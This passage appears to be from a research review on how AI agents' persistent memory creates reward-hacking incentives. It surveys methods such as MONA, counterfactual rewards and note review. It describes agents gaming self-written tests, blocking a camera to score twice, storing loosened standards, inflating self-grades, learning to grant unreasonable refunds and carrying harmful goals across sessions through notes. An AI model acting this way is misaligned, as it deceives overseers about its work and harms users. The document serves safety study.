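Freezing a reward function can also preserve a bad one. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob rates being shown conspiracies at −100, but once he believes in them he rates it at 100. A recommender that optimizes for his initial preferences does not try to convert him. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the developers learn his preferences, the recommender keeps showing them to him, and would draw him back if he ever changed his mind. Relearning his preferences at intervals may not help, because he may keep saying that he wants to see conspiracies.

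A memory store can lock in a standard in the same way. The standard in force at session 20 includes whatever earlier sessions wrote to the store. If session 3 accidentally stored a looser standard, the grader judges later writes by that standard, and the writer may get more reward by keeping the user's corrections out of the store.

The same paper proposes a stricter rule, under which every reward function the user might come to have must rate a policy at least as highly as doing nothing. If this rule were applied to memory, both the old standard and the new one would have to rate session 2 at least as highly as a session with no note. The loosened standard fails because the old standard gives the resulting work a 3 instead of a 4, but the user's real instruction about the prototype fails for the same reason. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the rule.

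A *counterfactual reward function* is a more promising way to let the standard change. The agent works out what the reward function would have become if a fixed, safe policy had been acting, and scores the actual outcomes by that. If Θ̃ₜ is this counterfactual version at step t, the agent maximises the expected value of

> Σ_{t > k} R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)

In the rocks and diamonds example, the safe policy might go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the parameters can predict that, under that policy, the parameters would come to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Under the same three assumptions, the agent's only possible incentive to influence the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Everitt and colleagues consider this mostly desirable but warn that an agent might seek information by unwelcome means, such as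 interrogating the user.

For memory, the safe policy could be a default writer that copies only the user's instructions into the standards field. The grader would then use the standards that this writer would have stored. If the user said that compiling is enough, the default writer records it, the work in session 2 earns 9, and the agent's note earns a total of 10. If the agent invented the rule, the default writer doesn't record it, and the note earns a total of 4. A grader using a standard frozen before session 1 can't distinguish these two cases.

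However, the counterfactual can leave out real corrections. If the user tells the agent to stop filling its reports with tables, a strict counterfactual excludes that instruction if a safe agent wouldn't have prompted it. The counterfactual also requires predicting what the user would have said in a conversation that never took place. Running the default writer on the real transcript is easier and keeps the correction, but the agent can still influence what the user says.

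Everitt and colleagues also describe *direct learning*, in which the agent treats what the user provides as evidence about what the user wants. A rule the agent made up isn't evidence of what the user wants, so the agent gains nothing by storing it. But somebody has to specify how a user's wishes lead to the user's statements, because the agent never observes the wishes and so can't learn this from data.

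### Scores that agents give their own work

Some agents already save each attempt at a task with a score, then use the scores to judge which attempts to copy. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) studies agents that assign these scores themselves, without access to the right answers. The model's weights stay frozen, so training doesn't reward the agent for writing notes. The scores still act as rewards because they change how the agent uses its past attempts.

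The researchers first had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as right, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini. The method for establishing the true answers varied, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

The main experiment used the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar earlier attempts, sees their scores, makes a plan and writes a query. It then grades and saves the query. Asadolahi and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no memory and one that used their correction method, LUCID.

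LUCID lowers the scores of saved attempts that look wrong, without using the correct answer. It flags a query if it crashes, runs too long or gives different results when run twice. It also flags a query that returns nothing for a question that should have an answer, or that filters on a name that isn't in the question. About 90% of the flagged attempts were wrong, compared with about 46% of all attempts.

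| Agent | First run | Second run | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Adding self-graded memory improved results, and correcting the scores improved them by more. The difference between LUCID and plain self-grading was statistically significant in both runs, but two runs are too few to say how large the benefit usually is.

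The inflated scores also led to further errors. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four attempts it retrieved was a wrong one marked as right, and 61% wrong when all four were. The pattern held within each level of difficulty, which suggests it wasn't just that harder questions retrieved more of these mismarked attempts. Retrieval ignored the scores, so they could only have affected the agent's answers by changing how much it trusted the attempts it retrieved.

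Asadolahi and colleagues put these measurements into a simple model of the loop. It predicted that 45% of the attempts marked as right would be wrong, and the observed share was 42%. Without the feedback from old errors to new ones, the model predicted only 28%.

Current-reward-function evaluation would not have fixed these scores, because they were wrong when the agent wrote them and freezing a lenient grader does not make it stricter. A stronger grader helped only a little. On the factual questions, regrading with GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between Haiku's stored scores and the truth from 0.22 to only 0.32, because GPT-5.4's errors tended to coincide with Haiku's. Checking the answers against retrieved documents raised the correlation to 0.81.

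## Rewarding a memory write for its predicted usefulness

In *write-time approval*, an overseer judges each note when the agent writes it, before any later session has read it, by predicting how much it will help. The trainer uses that judgement as the reward. As under a credit cut, training ignores later sessions' scores, but the agent again has a reason to keep useful notes.

The general method is MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Training is myopic because it optimizes only the current step, and approval is non-myopic because the overseer considers what comes after. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on language models and in a gridworld, but not on persistent memory.

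### The objective and the incentives that remain

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent could store a loosened standard in memory and then do less work under it. In a *single-step* hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

At state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value on the first line below. MONA uses the second line instead:

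> ordinary: r(sᵢ, a) + E[sum of the rewards from all later steps]
>
> MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, and may take far longer to judge an action than the agent took to act. But the approval must not depend on the action's actual effects. If rᴬ is always zero, MONA reduces to the plain credit cut.

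Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues to prove that MONA narrows an agent's control incentives. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing its action at step i has a control incentive over the state and reward at that step and every later one. With MONA, it has a control incentive only over sᵢ and the immediate reward and approval, because no path runs from the action through a later state to a reward that counts toward its objective. A path does run from the action through the current state to the approval, so the agent can still gain by influencing the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

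Such an agent learns an optimal policy for the whole task if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results measure success by the task's own reward. When that reward has a flaw, an overseer who predicts it perfectly will approve of actions that exploit the flaw, so the overseer has to predict what the designers want rather than the reward.

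### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the experiment closest to the loosened standard, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes the tests that later grade its own code. The model receives a short programming problem and writes ten tests. A frozen copy of the model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The model then writes a solution. Its reward for the solution is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for long code. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

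Both training methods used the same rewards on the same 649 problems, with ten random seeds each. Ordinary reinforcement learning counted the reward for the code that followed when it reinforced the tests, whereas MONA counted only the tests' own rating. Farquhar and colleagues also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

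After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the model's solution returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a solution that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model's solutions just returned a constant. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

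Both models tried strategies of this kind during training, so MONA didn't succeed merely because its model never found them. But the rating ignored coverage, so it didn't reward the MONA model for thorough tests either. That model probably kept writing reasonable tests because it had started out doing so. A memory writer that started with poor notes would need an overseer who could also teach it what a good note contains.

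### The camera and the boxes

The gridworld tests longer strategies. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box per episode. But an agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then get both boxes into the hole.

To set the approval, Farquhar and colleagues first worked out the best policy under a corrected reward, which adds 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box. The approval for an action was the value, under that policy, of the situation the action led to. An agent that looked one step ahead with this approval did the task as intended. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often.

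They repeated the comparison with a small neural network trained by PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from their released data, and adds new runs in which the approval comes from a learned model:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
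| MONA with learned approval, best calibrated run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training removed this behavior in about as many steps as the agent needed to learn the task from scratch. Because the agent was already using the hack when training began, this is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just make the hack harder to discover.

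They also added random errors to the approval, because real overseers make mistakes. The larger the errors, the less reliably the one-step agent did the task. Letting the agent look a few more steps ahead recovered much of the lost reliability, and even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, an expected loss from a credit cut, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

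Heath's learned approval is the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of the hack, with a separate model predicting each. None of the learned versions brought strong hacking back, but this is weak evidence of safety. The agent in the best run mostly failed at the task after 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, so the effect of learned approval on a fully trained agent remains unknown.

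### Approval that depends on outcomes

The frozen-model result described earlier comes from a loan-application experiment. In that experiment, ordinary training taught a language model to pass forbidden information to its later self, and MONA prevented this as long as the overseer's approval didn't depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its real consequences.

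They list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Each has a counterpart for memory:

| Basis for the approval | Counterpart for a note |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task | Whether the note would help the overseer do session 2 |
| The overseer's forecast, with the agent finishing the task | Whether the note should help the agent do session 2 |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor | A prediction market or a model that predicts the effect |
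| A simulation in which the overseer finishes | A person does a trial session 2 with the note |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes | The agent does a trial session 2 with the note |
| The real outcome | The reward from session 2 |

The first option is very restrictive, because the overseer must be able to do the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, since people often find it easier to judge a plan than to produce one. A stronger predictor can recognise more good plans, but it may also predict that a hack will succeed and output only the high expected reward. The note can mislead a person in a trial session without their noticing. The last option is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

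Nobody has yet tested this whole range in a realistic setting. Heath built software to explore part of it in the gridworld, including deliberately misspecified approval, but the short training runs don't show where hacking would return.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't stop single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, because that takes only one action. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They think single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, but they offer a practical argument for this, not a proof.

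A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. An agent can take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn approval, and then find the remaining steps within its horizon. A model may also pursue a hack for reasons that this training didn't create. In another language-model experiment, on auctions, the two agents never settled into the collusion the researchers expected under ordinary training, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

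The method also limits the agent's capability, because the agent doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, except possibly where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

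### Approving a note when the agent writes it

To apply MONA to memory, a developer can treat the write at the end of a session as one step:

1. The agent finishes session 1, earns r₁ and proposes a note w.
2. The overseer reads the note, the transcript of session 1 and the store as it stood before the write.
3. The overseer forecasts A(w), the change in the worth of later work compared with storing no note.
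4. The trainer credits the write with r₁ + A(w) and with nothing from later sessions.

The table shows the running example's totals for an overseer who correctly forecasts the change in worth and for one who misjudges the loosened standard.

| Note written in session 1 | Correct forecast | Total | Mistaken forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accurate project record | +3 | 4 | +3 | 4 |
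| Loosened standard | −1 | 0 | +5 | 6 |

With correct forecasts, training encourages the accurate record and discourages the loosened standard, so the design restores what the credit cut loses. With the mistaken forecast, the loosened standard gets the highest score, 6, even though the trainer never looked at session 2.

An overseer could easily give the note +5 by mistake, because session 2 scores 9 with the loosened standard and 4 with no note, and +5 correctly forecasts that difference. But an overseer who forecasts the score instead of the quality of the work brings the harmful incentive back in full, even if they understand the grader well. The same happens if a developer trains an approval model on records of which notes preceded high scores. The overseer has to forecast how good the work will be by the user's standards, which is harder to check against data.

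Occasional misjudgements matter because training selects for them. The loosened standard deserves a score of −1, so it outscores a correctly judged record only if the overseer overrates it by more than 4. Suppose errors on harmful notes are normally distributed and independent across notes. With a standard deviation of 1, about one harmful note in 32,000 would outscore the record. With a standard deviation of 2, about one in 44 would, and training would find such notes quickly. Real errors are probably not independent, since an overseer who falls for one phrasing is likely to fall for it again.

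The overseer can catch many invented standards by checking the transcript. If the AI writes a note that the team accepts any feature that compiles, the overseer can look for where the user said so. If the user did say it, the overseer should approve the note. The overseer can also reject a note that is true but useful only for raising the score, such as a note that the grader never opens the test logs.

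The agent still has an incentive to make a note look more useful than it is. It might write "confirmed with the user" beside a guess, or steer the conversation so that a vague remark seems to support the note. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain its action before the overseer judges it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. For memory, it seems safer for the overseer to check the note against the transcript before seeing the agent's explanation.

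As with decoupled approval, the overseer also needs a standard that the agent can't edit.

Small memory writes are easier to judge, but an overseer may miss their combined effect. For example, one entry might state that prototypes only need to compile, and another that the current release is a prototype. An overseer who sees each entry alone could approve both, even if together they loosen the standard for the release. If the trainer rewards each entry only for its own approval, the agent gains nothing from planning the combination, but it could still write it by accident. The overseer should therefore see the earlier entries too, while the trainer still rewards each entry separately.

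Finally, some useful notes will go unrewarded. A remark that the clock on the test machine runs two minutes slow may look trivial in session 1 but explain a failing test in session 10. A system trained in the ordinary way on later reward could eventually learn to keep such remarks, but an overseer who sees no use for them will not reward them. The size of this loss depends on the work, but it is probably much smaller than in Go, because a competent colleague can usually tell what belongs in a hand-over note.

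### Early questions in MemBuilder

Some methods for training memory already reward notes soon after the agent writes them. They do this to give more frequent feedback, not to remove an incentive, but they show how well early reward can train an agent to write notes.

*MemBuilder* describes one in which a model with 4 billion parameters maintains a user profile, dated events, facts and procedures. Before reinforcement learning begins, a stronger model reads each session together with up to 20 related older memories and writes five questions with answers. During training, the writer makes eight attempts at storing each session. Another model answers the questions from each resulting memory, and a judge compares the answers with the reference answers. The reward is

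> r = [1 if the output is valid, otherwise 0] × (share of answers correct) × (1 − 0.8ℓ)

where ℓ runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how far the length of the notes departs from that of an expert model's notes. With four of five answers correct, a memory of reasonable length earns 0.8, and one with the full length penalty earns 0.16.

Before this stage, the writer learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures below are the percentages of questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly. All the training conversations came from LongMemEval.

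| Training of the memory writer | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | PerLTQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.07 | 56.00 | 76.85 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 79.31 | 62.75 | 82.19 |
| Imitation only | 81.74 | 84.25 | 91.67 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 84.23 | 85.75 | 93.14 |

Early reward raised an untrained writer's score by 11 points on LoCoMo and by less on the other two benchmarks. It added only 1.5 to 2.5 points when the writer had first been trained by imitation. The final writer still slightly outscored its teacher on all three benchmarks, so it learned something from the questions that it had not learned from imitation. In one example, a user replaces a French press with a new coffee method. The writer trained only by imitation overwrote the old method, while the fully trained writer kept it and added the new method as a second version.

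An ablation varied how many sessions received question-based reward. When only one session in eight received it, accuracy on LoCoMo fell to 80.92%, below the 81.74% from imitation alone. This is limited evidence for early reward because every version trained for the same number of epochs, so the sparse versions received less feedback in total, and the model still received rewards for valid formatting and suitable length in the remaining sessions. No version received its reward at the end of the conversation instead, so the experiment doesn't compare early and late reward.

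The four kinds of memory share one reward. In another ablation, with a smaller training set, *MemBuilder* reports that quadrupling the weight of the updates for whichever kind the answering model retrieved most often raised accuracy from 82.82% to 84.04%. Weights above four made results worse.

The reward is based on questions about the session the writer has just stored and its connections to earlier ones, much like the local reward in Memory-R2. It uses no real later outcome, so a later session can't add to it, and the writer can't change the questions or the reference answers. In the running example, the accurate record would raise the reward on a question about which fixes had failed, and an invented standard would lower it on a question about what the user required.

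But this is closer to a small simulated session than to write-time approval in the MONA sense, because the score comes from what another model does with the memory. Like the quizzes of Jia and colleagues, the questions mainly test whether the memory preserves what people said. The reference answers can also be wrong. Human reviewers judged them correct for 92 of 100 sampled questions, and most of the errors involved dates.

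### A learned judge in All-in-One Memory

A judge that scores the notes themselves is closer to an overseer. *All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge for an agent that answers questions about long histories. A fixed procedure first divides the history into events. The agent then sees the question, searches the events, and after each search either adds notes to a working memory or skips the results. When the agent stops searching, a frozen model answers the question from the notes.

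The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters that scores every action from 1 to 100. It first learned from 1,248 examples scored by rules, such as whether a note cites evidence that the working memory still lacked. It then learned from 358 pairs of score sequences to prefer a stronger model's judgements over those rules. This second stage was meant to catch faults that the rules miss. Two sets of notes about a planned camping trip matched the correct evidence equally well, but the judge gave 0.92 to the set that kept to the planned trip and 0.54 to the set that repeatedly confused it with an earlier one.

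On LoCoMo, the trained agent reached an F1 of 61.0, compared with 55.8 for the base model and 58.7 for the best competing system. F1 fell to 57.9 without the rule-based stage of the judge's training and to 58.8 without the preference stage. The agent also averaged 74.7 on MemoryAgentBench, 8.3 points above the next-best system. Wang and colleagues did not test a version of their agent rewarded only for correct final answers, so the results don't show how much the judge improves on outcome reward.

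The judge has instructions not to grade the final answer, but it still relies on hindsight because it sees the question, the reference answer, the evidence that people marked as relevant, and everything the agent did, including its actions after each note. In a benchmark, the agent can't influence the question or the reference answer. With a persistent memory store, however, nobody knows the later questions when the agent writes. If a developer waited for session 2 to supply them, the note could affect what the user asks, and so affect its own grade.

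The training isn't myopic either, because Wang and colleagues average the scores within each type of action, then across the types, and give the result to the whole attempt as its reward. Suppose one attempt scores 80 for its search, 80 for its note and 60 for its decision to stop, for an average of 73.3. A second attempt scores 80, 50 and 95, for an average of 75. Training then favours the second attempt, including its worse note, because a later action scored well.

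A developer could remove this effect by giving each action only its own score, which the judge already produces. The judge would also have to score each note before seeing what the agent did next and predict, without a reference answer, which facts later sessions will need. Wang and colleagues did not test their judge on that task, and their agent's notes last only until it has answered one question.

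## How memory can go wrong when no reward drives it

Overseer approval and credit cuts both change which notes training reinforces, but every stored note still affects the sessions that read it. Removing the incentive therefore makes a memory store safe only if the store is stable, meaning that unrewarded influence seldom harms it. Even random recommendations made users' interests drift, and experiments so far suggest that current memory stores are not very stable either. Cutting credit during training leaves three sources of harm: errors that build up in the notes, goals the model already has from other training, and selection among notes while the system is in use.

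### Errors that build up through rewriting

Many agents store lessons instead of full records. After each task, a language model reads its lessons and a log of the latest attempt, then writes a revised set of lessons, which becomes the starting point for the next revision. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran this loop over long periods in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Their tasks included simulated household chores, science experiments, online shopping and phone apps, as well as ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

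In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 ARC-AGI problems with 100% accuracy without memory. It then went through the same problems again, updating the lessons in its memory after each one with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show that this is roughly the share it still solved.) When the model distilled all the solutions in one update instead, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The damage therefore came from rewriting the lessons piece by piece rather than from the solutions.

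Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment ten times on 33 problems that the model sometimes solved without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. A small fall was likely anyway because they had picked problems the model had already solved, but that can't explain the much larger fall between the first round and the tenth.

On other tasks, lessons often helped at first and then stopped helping. In the simulated shop, the success rate was 64% with lessons from 8 examples but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Stronger models had the problem too. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its own memory and tested it on ARC-AGI puzzles with four different models:

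| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with memory at the end than without it.

Lead author Zhang's summary in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* attributes the decline to how language models write. The model generates each revision anew, so unusual details tend to drop out and the lesson drifts towards what the model predicts a good lesson looks like. One early lesson for recolouring the largest object was to compare sizes. After 50 rewrites, it was to find the maximum of an unspecified "numeric attribute". Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. One from the science tasks recommended a lighter or an oven for changing the state of a substance,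 although many of those tasks call for cooling.

This is evidence of unrewarded drift because the model's weights stayed fixed and no later score reinforced the writing of any lesson. Blocking credit for memory writes would therefore have made no difference.

The experiments measured how well agents did their tasks, not whether users' standards survived rewriting. But standards can probably lose their conditions in the same way. In the running example, the user might say that the prototype only needs to compile. After a few rewrites, the note might say that features only need to compile. The store would then contain a looser standard, even though the agent was never rewarded for loosening it.

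Agents that keep full records can still repeat their mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that save whole attempts and use them as examples. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, including its mistakes. If the agent then saved the new attempt, it could copy the mistake again in later tasks. The same kind of loop inflated the scores of agents that grade their own work.

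### Raw records, review and expiry

The most direct remedy for damage from rewriting is to keep the original records. Zhang and colleagues let an agent choose whether to keep raw examples, delete them or distil them into lessons. It mostly kept them, and it was about twice as accurate as an agent that had to distil its examples every round. An agent that could only keep or delete raw examples did as well or better. They also varied how GPT-5.4 updated its memory on the ARC-AGI puzzles:

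| Method of updating memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records | 76.6% |

Banning rewrites helped, and letting the agent delete bad lessons helped further. Hiding the old lessons also helped, presumably because their errors could no longer influence new ones. But even the best of these methods lost some information that the raw records kept.

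Raw records don't always work better than written lessons. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with one method of writing lessons and 70% with the best use of past logs. Records also grow without limit, so Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to distil them.

Careful distillation of past attempts can improve an agent's performance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that draws short lessons from past attempts and merges two only when following one amounts to following the other. On AppWorld, it reduced 290 lessons to 191 guidelines, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion from 79.8% to 89.3%. A 12-rule summary raised it only to 82.7%. The agent built this memory from a fixed set of earlier attempts and didn't keep revising it during the test,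 so the result doesn't conflict with the damage that Zhang and colleagues found.

How often a lesson recurs is a poor guide to whether it is right. Several of the IBM agent's attempts led to a rule to stop reading a list when a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the rule by hand. They write that they would not run a memory system unattended without some signal of whether its notes are correct or out of date.

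The notes therefore need review, and Xiong and colleagues measured how much the choice of reviewer affects performance. Their agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, answered questions about health records, planned driving routes and identified network attacks. One reviewer was a language model, and the other stood in for careful human review by checking each attempt against the correct answer. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly.

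| Memory policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Save every attempt | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Save what the model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| The same, and delete what it finds unhelpful | 32.04 | 34.02 | 53.08 |
| Save what matches the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| The same, and delete what proves unhelpful | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |

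Accurate review helped on every task, and deleting unhelpful entries helped further. When the language model decided what to delete, two of the three agents got worse, because it sometimes removed good examples. Real reviewers don't have an answer key, so their results would probably fall between these two.

Review also has to catch most bad notes to make a lasting difference. When one session in twenty adds a loosened standard, the chance that the store contains at least one passes 2/3 at the 22nd session, as calculated earlier. If a reviewer catches half of these notes, the chance still passes 2/3, but at the 44th session.

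If every note expires after ten sessions, the same chance levels off at 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, unless the agent copies the note into a new one first. Useful notes expire too, so the user may have to repeat standing instructions. A gentler option is to delete only the notes that the agent seldom retrieves. In the health-record task with accurate review, this cut the store from 1,012 entries to 302 with almost no change in accuracy. But it mainly saves space, because a mistaken note that the agent uses often, such as the rule about page limits, would survive.

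A developer should also be able to undo a bad revision. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a clean-up process in which Claude reads an existing memory store alongside transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. The old store stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Because Claude also reads the transcripts, it doesn't have to rely only on earlier summaries, although the new store can still contain mistakes.

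### Goals from other training

A model can write harmful notes because of goals it learned in other training. If it has learned to seek high ratings, for example, it may record ways to get them even when no reward reaches its memory writes. A credit cut stops rewards in later sessions from reinforcing this behaviour, but it doesn't remove the goal.

Memory can also change how a model applies the goals it already has. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, describes an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest to people. If it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems and saves that conclusion, it will apply the same values very differently in later sessions, without any training. Herd thinks such changes could be good or bad, and would be hard to block without also blocking useful learning. One reply predicted that memory would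 make most current alignment methods fail. Herd disagreed because these agents still have a language model at their core, and training that model well would still matter.

Herd's evidence was mostly anecdotal, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured a change of this kind in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved strategies from them. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its input, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

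The more serious concern is that a harmful goal could spread from one session to others. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that a model might adopt such a goal only in rare situations that pre-release tests never reach. If the goal concerned the distant future, the model would have a reason to pass it on to later sessions, and could do so through its notes. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers, though still quite unlikely with current models. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one session a harmful goal and found that notes sometimes carried it to later sessions, in some cases through 100 sessions of unrelated work. No spread occurred in neutral control runs, and reviewing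 the notes roughly halved it in the others.

Measures against this source of harm must address the model's goals as well as its notes. Redwood Research suggests training models to have a more stable character, auditing them repeatedly during deployment and adding controls against this kind of spread. An audit should use the system's real memory store, because a model that behaves well with an empty store may behave badly with a full one. A developer can also delete a text store and return to the original weights. This removes goals that came from the notes, but not those that came from training. It also deletes useful notes.

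### Selection among notes in deployment

Notes can also undergo selection without any change to the model's weights. If an agent favours notes that led to high scores, as MemQ does, it uses those notes more and others fall out of use. A note spreads further if agents copy it into new notes.

Shao and colleagues observed this in a simulated customer service agent that stored its past interactions along with their ratings. Its behaviour was steady until about the 60th round, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single run, but they also gave leading models 40 sets of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had scored well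 but were bad for the user or the business. None of the models did so without memory. The researchers wrote the experiences by hand to make the shortcut tempting, so the test shows how readily models follow highly rated experiences, not how often such experiences arise.

Selection could in principle favour notes that carry long-term harmful goals, but simpler problems will probably appear first. Judging notes by the results of six-month projects allows few rounds of selection, and notes that bring quick results will have spread further in the meantime. The model's fixed weights also limit how far text can change its behaviour. If training has not already given the model such goals, notes are less likely to introduce them.

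However, a deployed agent may return to the same project for months, which gives it more reason to think about distant consequences than a short training task does. Companies also run many copies of an agent at once, so even a rare note has many chances to appear. But the best evidence so far, the refund habit, is a short-sighted shortcut, which fits the more modest expectation.

Shao and colleagues' instruction to treat memories as references also reduced unsafe choices here, from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. A developer could go further and hide past ratings from the agent, but the agent would then learn less from honest feedback. Keeping separate memory stores for separate projects would limit how far a bad note could spread.

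Another option is to test each lesson before keeping it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a lesson on similar tasks, on cases near the limits of where it should apply, and on older tasks. In its preliminary study, lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm near those limits, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors built up especially when the agent kept lessons only because they improved results on the task they came from.

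These tests also select among notes, so, like an overseer, they need a standard that the agent can't edit.
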